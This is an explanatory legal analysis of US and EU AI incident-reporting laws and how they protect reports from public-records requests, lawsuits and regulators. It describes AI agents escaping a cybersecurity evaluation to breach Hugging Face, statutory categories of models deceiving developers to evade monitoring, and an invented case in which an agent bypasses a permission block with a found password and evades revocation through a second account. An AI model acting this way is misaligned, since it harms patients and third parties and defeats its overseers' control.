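# Legal protection for information that AI developers report to regulators

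## What AI developers report, and who may try to obtain it

Companies that build the most capable AI models must now tell governments when certain things go wrong with them. The European Union has required such reports since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, and several bills in the US Congress would add a federal duty. These reports can harm the companies that write them, because they may reveal business secrets or a weakness that others could exploit, or amount to an admission that a product injured somebody. Lawmakers have therefore given many of these reports legal protections, which govern who besides the receiving authority may read them and what those readers may do with them.

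Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had similar rules for decades. Supporters argue that companies report earlier and more frankly when their disclosures are less likely to be used against them. Critics reply that the same rules can keep the public, and the people a company harmed, from learning what the company knew. The effects depend on the details of the rules, because "confidential" can mean several things in law. For example, a rule that stops a journalist from getting a report does not by itself keep the report out of court.

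Most legal protections cover the incident report that a developer files, not the facts described in it. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records, for example, others can still use witnesses and computer logs to prove the deletion, even if the report is protected.

### What state and European law requires

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is better known by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must report a "critical safety incident", and Illinois has copied California's definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, lists four kinds:

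- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
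- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four require actual harm, and many events that would alarm a safety researcher do not meet that requirement.

A company could fit its initial report on one page. Under the reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's form covers the date of the event, why it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Companies are more likely to disclose sensitive technical detail later, in an amended report or in answers to officials' questions.

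Besides incident reports, large developers must periodically send both states summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the authorities. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and the duty to report incidents begins when the act takes effect the following January.

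Both states require every frontier developer to report, including small companies with very large models, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's definitions but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of California's 15 days. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

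Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident can be a death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most other leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

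### What the federal bills would add

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A September 2026 explainer by CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, listed other duties that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach, investor impact or injured consumer, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

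The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the bill aimed most directly at that gap. It would cover developers and models that the Commerce Department designates as potentially significant risks. Developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal weights, new capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, and near misses, where only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented serious harm. Their reports would be much fuller than California's and would include known attack methods and safeguard failures where relevant. The bill also contains broad protections covering public-records requests, lawsuits, enforcement and privilege.

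Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill starts from the state definition but removes a few words, so that theft of model weights and loss of control would count whether or not anyone was hurt, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also indicates. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations.

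A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would send reports to the Department of Homeland Security and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Moran on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

The reporting terms compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
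|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
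| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation, each day counting separately | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | In committee; revised version put forward |
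| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |

California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In the last weeks of 2026, Trahan reworked the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not signed on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July text would have barred any new state obligations on incident reporting. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.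 It would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The last of the three, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require incident reporting and set civil penalties, while leaving states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

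None of these bills has passed either chamber. All lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses, and Lau and colleagues found that Democrats and outside groups already have AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda.

A federal law could also change what the states receive. California and Illinois can both designate a federal reporting regime as equivalent to their own, and a developer may then comply with the federal rules instead. Those rules need not require any report to the state. If they don't, only the federal government would hold the incident report, and access to it would depend on federal protections.

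### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union of the breach. Officials in California said it fell below the state's reporting threshold. The public learned of it from the companies, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Lawsuits and subpoenas came later.

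California's position follows from the definition. The agents had escaped their developer's control in the ordinary sense, but nobody had died or suffered a bodily injury. The deception category doesn't require an injury, though a developer could dispute whether its agents had deceived the company itself, and whether they had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Europe's code of practice, by contrast, sets a specific deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

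The federal bills would have led to different results. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours, since loss of control would be enough to require a report. Moran's bill covers a model that tries to gain unauthorised access to systems, but it exempts behaviour that arises solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, but breaking into a real outside company was presumably not part of the design, so the exemption might not have applied, though this is debatable.

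The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before sponsors introduced the bill. The bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

This history shows that what the public finds out depends on more than protections, because the law must first require a report. Even then, the official public record will be limited. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly reports on the incidents it reviews, but with the information anonymised and aggregated. Illinois has until 2029 to produce its first report.

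### Who might want a report

Journalists and rival companies would usually start with a public-records law, which lets anyone request documents that the government holds. The federal one is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and every state has its own version. A disclosure exemption can stop these requests by allowing or requiring an agency to withhold a document. California and Illinois both exempt critical safety incident reports. Trade-secret law may also limit what rivals can obtain. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Developers can often black out trade secrets in documents they have to publish.

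People who have been hurt have a stronger tool in discovery, which lets each side in a US lawsuit compel the other side, and sometimes outsiders, to hand over documents and testimony. An exemption from a public-records law does not generally block discovery. To keep a document out of a lawsuit, a developer needs an evidentiary bar, a rule that the document may not be obtained in discovery, admitted in evidence, or both. Without one, the developer can try to rely on privilege, the right to withhold certain communications from a court. Privilege mainly covers a client's confidential communications with a lawyer and "work product", the material prepared for litigation. But showing a privileged document to an outsider can cause waiver, the loss of the privilege, and a regulator can count as an outsider.

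Secrecy does not protect a developer from an enforcement agency that already has its report. The developer instead needs a use restriction, which bars a regulator from basing regulation or enforcement on what the company reported. Such restrictions normally come with an independent-source rule, which still lets the agency prove the same facts with evidence it obtained in some other way. A related protection, the safe harbour, promises reduced or no legal consequences to a company that meets set conditions, such as reporting promptly and honestly.

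Legislators face the fewest obstacles to obtaining these reports. Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislatures, though they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of certain reports, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or continuing. Restricting how agencies use the reports would not prevent a committee from holding a hearing that embarrasses the developer.

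Everyone wants to keep these reports from foreign states, which are the hardest readers to stop by legal means because their spies do not request documents through the courts. Disclosure exemptions help a little, since people of any nationality can make a FOIA request, but the main defences are secure systems and limits on which officials can open the file. Governments can also classify information, which means formally marking it as secret on national-security grounds so that only people with security clearance may see it. A company's own report is not classified merely because it is sensitive.

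### An invented incident

To see how these rules interact, it helps to follow one set of documents through all of them. The incident below is invented.

In February 2027, a large frontier developer in California supplies an AI agent to a firm that maintains hospital software. A technician asks the agent to free up storage at a hospital in Chicago. The agent hits a permission block, finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it, and shuts down the server that handles medication orders. When engineers revoke its access, it continues from a second account it has created. They take three hours to stop it. Nurses switch to paper, and a patient who receives a second dose of a blood thinner bleeds badly and suffers a lasting injury.

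The developer's lawyers conclude at noon on a Monday that this was probably a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The Illinois statute does not define "loss of control", so they could have argued otherwise, but they decide to report. Illinois must have the report by noon on Thursday. The developer sends the same report to New York, and to California well within its 15 days. It sells the model in Europe too, so it also notifies the AI Office. By the end of the month five sets of documents exist:

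- **The incident report and its drafts.** The filed version is two pages long. In an early draft, an engineer wrote that the team had known since December that the agent would use passwords it came across. That sentence is not in the final version.
- **The server logs.** The developer's and the hospital's computers recorded every command automatically, and would have done so if nobody had ever filed a report.
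- **The forensic study.** The developer's outside law firm hired a security company to work out what went wrong and to help it prepare for a lawsuit.
- **The safeguards appendix.** Illinois officials asked for more detail, and the developer sent them a description of how it monitors its agents and how this one slipped through. A competitor could learn from it, and so could an attacker.
- **The threat note.** A federal agency gave the developer's few cleared employees a classified warning that a foreign group had been trying to provoke the same behaviour in other companies' agents.

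The patient's lawyer wants all five. A reporter in Chicago has asked the state for the report and the appendix. The Illinois Attorney General already has both and is considering whether to sue.

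## Exemption from public-records requests

Illinois's AI law exempts from public-records requests any critical safety incident report that the state's emergency agency or Attorney General receives. Neither office would have to show that the report contains a business secret or that releasing it would harm anyone. A reporter in Chicago who requested one would probably be refused quickly, since Illinois agencies normally have five business days to answer a records request.

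If Congress had not provided such a clause, federal officials would have to fit the same two-page report under one of FOIA's general exemptions, and the reporter requesting it could contest every step. A special exemption spares the agency and the developer that dispute, which is more useful the more likely they would be to lose it.

### How a federal agency would handle the request

Suppose the developer had also sent its report to the Commerce Department, under a law with no clause on public records. The reporter files a FOIA request. The department has 20 working days to respond, but often takes much longer. It must release the report unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If the reporter sues, the department has to justify what it withheld, and the judge decides without deferring to the department.

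Exemption 1 covers classified documents, and the incident report is not classified. The department would instead turn to Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from a person or company and that is "privileged or confidential".

The reporter could start by disputing that the report is commercial. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the business consequences of releasing it are not enough alone. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, took a similarly narrow view in 2025 when it ruled that federal contractors' figures on the race and sex of their workers were not commercial. An account of how an AI product works and how its maker monitors it is probably commercial, but it is less clear that the bare fact of a patient's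 injury is.

The harder issue is whether the report is "confidential", and courts have twice changed how they decide this. Under a test that the D.C. Circuit adopted in 1974, an agency generally had to show that disclosure would either make such information harder to get in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. Competitive harm meant that a rival could exploit the information, so a company could not keep a report secret merely because it was embarrassing.

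The D.C. Circuit relaxed the test for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a case about safety incidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities set up an institute to study operating problems at their plants. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under FOIA and lost. The court held that volunteered information is confidential if the company that provided it would not customarily release it to the public.

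The group had warned that agencies and companies could agree to call their exchanges voluntary to keep them secret. The court rejected this argument because the commission had not used any power it might have had to compel the reports. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, dissented, objecting that nobody independent would any longer check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

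The 1974 test still applied to information that the government had compelled, so a mandatory AI incident report would have had weaker protection than a voluntary one. That difference would have mattered for a bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

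In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court removed most of the difference. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The shops' trade association opposed the release, and the Court sided with the association. It rejected the competitive-harm test because nothing in FOIA's text supports it. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

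This test appears to favour AI developers, since a company can meet it without proving any harm, but industry custom is mixed. OpenAI announced its own part in the Hugging Face breach, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, as Lau and colleagues recount. The reporter could argue that developers customarily publish at least an outline of such events. The developer would reply that it chooses what to publish and keeps the engineering detail private. Both are right, so a judge might well let the department withhold the detail but order it to release the date and a plain account of what happened. Facts that the hospital or the patient has already made public are not confidential.

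### The foreseeable-harm requirement

Congress added another requirement in 2016. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Argus Leader had filed its request years earlier, so the Supreme Court did not consider how this requirement affects Exemption 4.

Lower courts soon disagreed about the requirement to show harm. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal judge in San Francisco reasoned that the exemption protects confidentiality itself, which any release destroys. On this view, the requirement adds almost nothing. But in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a case from the same year about companies' bids to build a border wall, a judge in Washington required the agency to explain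 how disclosure would cause genuine harm to the companies' economic or business interests.

The Washington approach restores much of what the Supreme Court removed, and it would probably treat the invented documents differently. Releasing the safeguards appendix could help competitors and attackers, which is a concrete harm. Releasing the two-page report would mostly expose the developer to bad publicity and strengthen a lawsuit against it, and a judge might not accept those as harms Exemption 4 exists to prevent.

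None of this makes release likely. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold Boeing's technical documents on the 737 MAX, despite the public interest in two fatal crashes. But a developer deciding what to report could not be sure that Exemption 4 would cover all of it.

### What the states exempt

State legislators removed that uncertainty by exempting whole categories of documents. California's SB 53, in the section that Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and reports from employees. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law starting 1 January 2027.

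Illinois has the longest list of exempt records. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed also exempts the unredacted version of each developer's yearly outside audit and any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state. It amends the state's Freedom of Information Act to refer to the new exemptions, so an official who checks only that law will still find them.

A requester who is refused can appeal, but has few grounds for argument. In Illinois, the requester could go to a court or to the Public Access Counselor, who works for the Attorney General, whose office also holds the report. Either would mainly have to decide whether the document is an incident report submitted to the state. The public's interest in the injury would not affect that decision.

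However, the exemptions may not cover material sent after the original report. All three state clauses exempt a "report", and Illinois officials obtained the safeguards appendix by asking for more detail afterwards. If the developer filed it as an amendment to its report, the exemption should apply. If an engineer emailed it as an attachment, the reporter could argue that it is ordinary correspondence, and the state would have to rely on its general exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. A careful developer would label the appendix as an amended report.

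The exemptions also contain little about records that officials write themselves. The reporter could ask for the agency's letters to the developer, its internal emails or its record of meetings. Officials could withhold some of these on other grounds, and would presumably black out passages that repeat the report, but the AI law does not exempt every document about the incident.

Public-records laws cover only documents that a public body holds, so the reporter cannot use them to get the developer's drafts or its forensic study. But if a county runs the hospital, the hospital's copy of the server logs is a government record, and the AI law does not exempt it. To withhold the logs, the county would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for patient privacy and computer security.

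Copies that officials pass on are less protected from disclosure than the originals. New York's law explicitly keeps a report exempt when the receiving office sends it to another government body. That works within New York, but a state legislature cannot exempt federal agency records from FOIA. If California or New York sent a report to a federal agency, the agency would have to argue that Exemption 4 applies in order to withhold it. California's legislature is also subject to a separate open-records law, which SB 53 does not mention, though that law has its own exceptions.

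In all three states, an exemption from the records law generally allows an agency to withhold a document but does not forbid the agency to release it. A governor could publish the report after a public outcry without violating the records law, though trade-secret law might prevent it.

Two of the three states made mistakes in their cross-references. New York exempts reports on catastrophic risk from internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the duty to send them is in section 1422, while section 1421 is mainly about documents that developers must publish. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but its rules on employee reports are in Section 20, and Section 30 is a general provision about other legal duties. Neither mistake affects incident reports, and each legislature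 could fix its own by changing one number. Judges can often correct obvious slips, but courts usually read exemptions from disclosure narrowly, and a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the reports it was meant to protect.

All three clauses apply only to requests under public-records laws. New York's rule on hospital incidents goes further, shielding the data from both records requests and discovery in civil lawsuits. The RAISE Act contains only the first protection, so the developer can't use it to refuse a discovery request from the patient's lawyer.

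### How Congress can exempt a report

Congress can use Exemption 3 to do what the states did. The exemption covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or refer to particular types of information to be withheld. Once a document qualifies, nobody has to decide whether it is commercial or confidential, and the foreseeable-harm requirement does not apply.

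Since October 2009, any new statute that exempts information from disclosure under FOIA must also specifically cite the law's Exemption 3 paragraph, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). Congress added this requirement because members had complained that exemptions were going unnoticed in long bills.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act meets the condition. Paragraph (d)(2) of the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives exempts information submitted to the Secretary of Commerce and cites "paragraph (3)(B) of section 552(b)". That is part of the right paragraph, and Congress used the same citation in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Because the bill exempts "information" rather than a "report", it would cover the safeguards appendix however the developer sent it. The exemption would also apply at any other federal agency that received the information.

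The same sentence also overrides state and local disclosure laws, but it is loosely drafted. Information submitted to the Secretary "may not be disclosed under any State or local law" that requires disclosure. This is presumably meant to stop a reporter from getting a federal report from a state that has received a copy. Read literally, though, it could cover the same facts wherever a state or city holds them. For example, a developer could send its server logs to the Secretary and then argue that a county hospital may no longer release its own records of the same facts.

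A California appeals court rejected a similar argument in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009). The county wanted to withhold a digital map of its land parcels, citing a federal law that protects information about critical infrastructure submitted to the Department of Homeland Security. The court held that this law restricts governments that receive the information from the department, not the county that submitted its own map. But that law expressly refers to information "provided to a State or local government". Moran's bill has no such limit, and adding one would be safer than trusting judges to supply it.

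### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act also has a clause headed "FOIA exemption", but it is narrower and less carefully drafted. Section 5(r) of the version that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives exempts certain materials "under section 552 of title 5". The clause cites FOIA as a whole and does not mention paragraph (b)(3).

Two appeals courts have held that agencies could not use Exemption 3 because the statute they relied on lacked the required citation. Both cases concerned a rider to spending bills that restricts the release of data on guns that police have traced. Congress had passed versions of the rider before 2009, then passed it again in 2012 without citing Exemption 3. In *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2020), the appeals court in New York held that the rider therefore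 did not qualify. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice*, over a dissent that accused the majority of demanding magic words.

Section 5(r) has a stronger case for exemption than the gun rider, which did not mention FOIA. Its sponsors clearly meant to create a FOIA exemption, and one Congress cannot bind the next, so a judge might well give effect to such a plain statement. The counterargument is that the 2009 law requires a specific citation and Congress knows how to write one. The 2015 cybersecurity law, for instance, exempts information from section 552 in one clause and cites (b)(3)(B) in another, which would be odd if the first clause were enough. The drafters could avoid the dispute by adding "(b)(3)".

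Even a correct citation would not protect incident reports. Section 5(r) covers assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the government receives "pursuant to this section", and section 5 is about independent verification, in which licensed outside organisations assess the largest developers. Incident reports come under section 4, which has no FOIA exemption. If the Commerce Department ordered a special assessment after the hospital incident, the verifier's report would be exempt, but the developer's own incident report would not.

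Section 4 could strengthen a claim under Exemption 4. Developers would submit incident reports "confidentially", and the Under Secretary would have to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. These terms could provide the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Argus Leader*. They do not create an Exemption 3 statute, because they do not cite the paragraph, but they suggest that the sponsors expected the reports to stay private. The missing exemption therefore looks more like an oversight than a choice.

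State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, and the July text does not exempt those copies from state records laws. Illinois's own clause might cover a federal report that reached its Attorney General. In a state with no AI law, officials would have to rely on the state's general public-records exemptions. A reporter could send the same request to every state that had opted in and see which one released the most.

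The bill could leave developers with weaker protection than they have now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expects it to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Reports that California categorically exempts from disclosure would then go to the federal government, where only Exemption 4 would clearly be available. Some advocates of openness might prefer that result, since Exemption 4 requires an agency to justify its redactions and release the rest.

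The gap will matter more if Trahan's later revision keeps the July structure, because the revision's wider reporting duty would lead to more reports that have no exemption of their own. To close the gap, the revised bill would need a clause that covers section 4 and cites section 552(b)(3).

Even with an equivalent federal system, states would still hold some reports. New York, like California and Illinois, can let developers comply by following designated federal rules. But the New York State Senate's text requires those developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. The state's exemption should cover these copies, since developers would submit them under the same section of the law.

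### What the public gets instead

The public gets anonymised yearly summaries instead of the reports themselves. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The state's emergency office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

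New York's first summary is due a year later. Its office can add other information relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. The summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders, including those of the minority party. Illinois requires a summary with similar contents.

| Law or bill | Special exemption for incident reports | First anonymised summary |
|---|---|---|
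| California SB 53 | Yes, from the state records law | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, including copies sent to other state bodies | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from the state records law | 1 January 2029 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, from FOIA and from state and local records laws | None required |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No; Exemption 4 may apply | 1 January 2028 |

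The FRONTIER Act's summary would go to Congress and the President and would have to leave out anything that compromises a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a restriction the state laws do not spell out. Depending on how officials read that phrase, the summary could omit the explanation of why safeguards failed, which outside researchers would most want to know. If the government suspended a dangerous model with a final emergency order, it would have to publish the order with redactions. Moran's bill, which has the firmest exemption, provides for no public summary.

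The first official accounts of the February 2027 hospital incident would be the California and New York summaries due in January 2028. Illinois, where the patient was hurt, could wait another year to publish its own. None of the three summaries would name the developer or the hospital.

Anonymity is also difficult because only a handful of developers train models above the legal threshold, and the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that a state might receive one report in a year, or none. If California reported a single loss of control that injured a hospital patient, anyone who had followed the news could identify the company, but if officials wrote only that they had reviewed one incident, nobody could learn much from it. Aviation authorities can publish useful trends because they receive thousands of reports, and California's definition excludes most of the events that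 could build a comparable record. State officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the reporting threshold, so it need not appear in the first summary.

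## Trade secrets and redaction

The safeguards appendix is probably the most commercially valuable document from the hospital incident. If Illinois's public-records exemption did not cover it, the developer could argue that parts of it are trade secrets. The developer would have to prove that claim, which the exemption does not require.

Trade-secret claims matter even more for documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. The AI laws let developers redact trade secrets from these documents, and the developer initially decides what qualifies.

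### What makes the appendix a trade secret

Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret similarly. The information must have economic value because it is secret, but the owner does not have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. Rivals may discover the secret through their own research or by taking apart a product they bought, but they may not steal it or knowingly get it from someone who is breaking a promise of confidence.

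A developer has to show that specific information qualifies as a trade secret, so it can't just label a whole appendix secret. A statement that it logs every command its agents run would not qualify, because developers commonly do that. The exact patterns of behaviour that trigger an alarm would probably qualify, since a competitor could copy them and skip months of testing.

Suppose the appendix also reveals that the monitor checked each account separately, and so failed to connect the agent's second account with its first. Knowledge of a failure can also be a trade secret. The official comment on the model statute gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work, a result that could save a rival the same expense. The developer would have to show that knowledge of this flaw has that kind of value, not merely that the flaw is embarrassing.

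In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Giving the appendix to a regulator in confidence does not forfeit that right. But if the developer had emailed it to the hospital without a confidentiality agreement, or if Illinois posted it online, competitors could freely use it. A court might award the developer compensation from whoever was responsible, but it could not make the information secret again.

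The 2016 act gives whistleblowers immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If the developer had sent Illinois a misleading version of the appendix, an engineer could give the Attorney General the real one.

### What officials may do with it

If the appendix reached the Commerce Department, the federal Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) would bind the officials who read it. The act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of confidential business information they learn on the job, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Offenders must be removed from their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Prosecutions are rare, but the act also limits official disclosures by agencies. The D.C. Circuit has held that it covers at least everything that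 FOIA's Exemption 4 covers, so an agency usually can't choose to release that information.

The Trade Secrets Act does not itself let a company sue. Chrysler tried to use it in the 1970s, after someone requested government records about its employment of women and minorities. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to block the release. However, the company could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful. Lawyers call this a "reverse-FOIA" suit.

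Since 1987 an executive order has generally required agencies to warn a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and to consider its objections. A developer has reason to make those objections thorough, because if it later sues to block the release (a reverse-FOIA suit), the judge normally considers only whether the agency decided reasonably on the material in front of it. A reporter who sues for a withheld document, by contrast, gets a fresh decision from the judge.

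A company can also argue that disclosure takes its property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. *Monsanto* was about this, and the disputed material was safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on studies of the health and environmental effects of its pesticides, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to be allowed to sell them. The Court agreed that the studies could be property, but its answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

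- Before October 1972, the law promised nothing about confidentiality, so disclosure took nothing from the company.
- From then until September 1978, the statute promised to protect material that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that material could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the statute said openly that the agency could release health and safety data. A company that submitted data on those terms had no claim.

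The remedy was money, not an order to stop the disclosure.

Congress could therefore require AI developers to publish much more about safety, as long as it said so before they submitted the information. Revealing past reports could be expensive for the government if the law had promised to keep them secret. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has developers file incident reports "confidentially", which would help them argue that the law promised secrecy. Advance notice doesn't always make a disclosure law valid, though. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the tobacco companies had advance notice.

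The federal Trade Secrets Act does not cover state officials, so in Illinois a developer would have to rely on state law. California's officials must consider trade secrets before sharing an incident report, but the statute does not require the recipients to promise confidentiality, so a careful official would ask for that promise first.

### How developers may redact what they publish

The AI laws' redaction rules apply to published documents, not to incident reports or the appendix. But a document published later may cover some of the same information as the appendix. After the hospital incident, the developer would probably revise its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. If the change was material, the developer would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Explaining why its monitor now links accounts could reveal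 both the old flaw and the fix.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of material is missing and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The developer must keep the full text for five years. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's final RAISE Act sets the same conditions.

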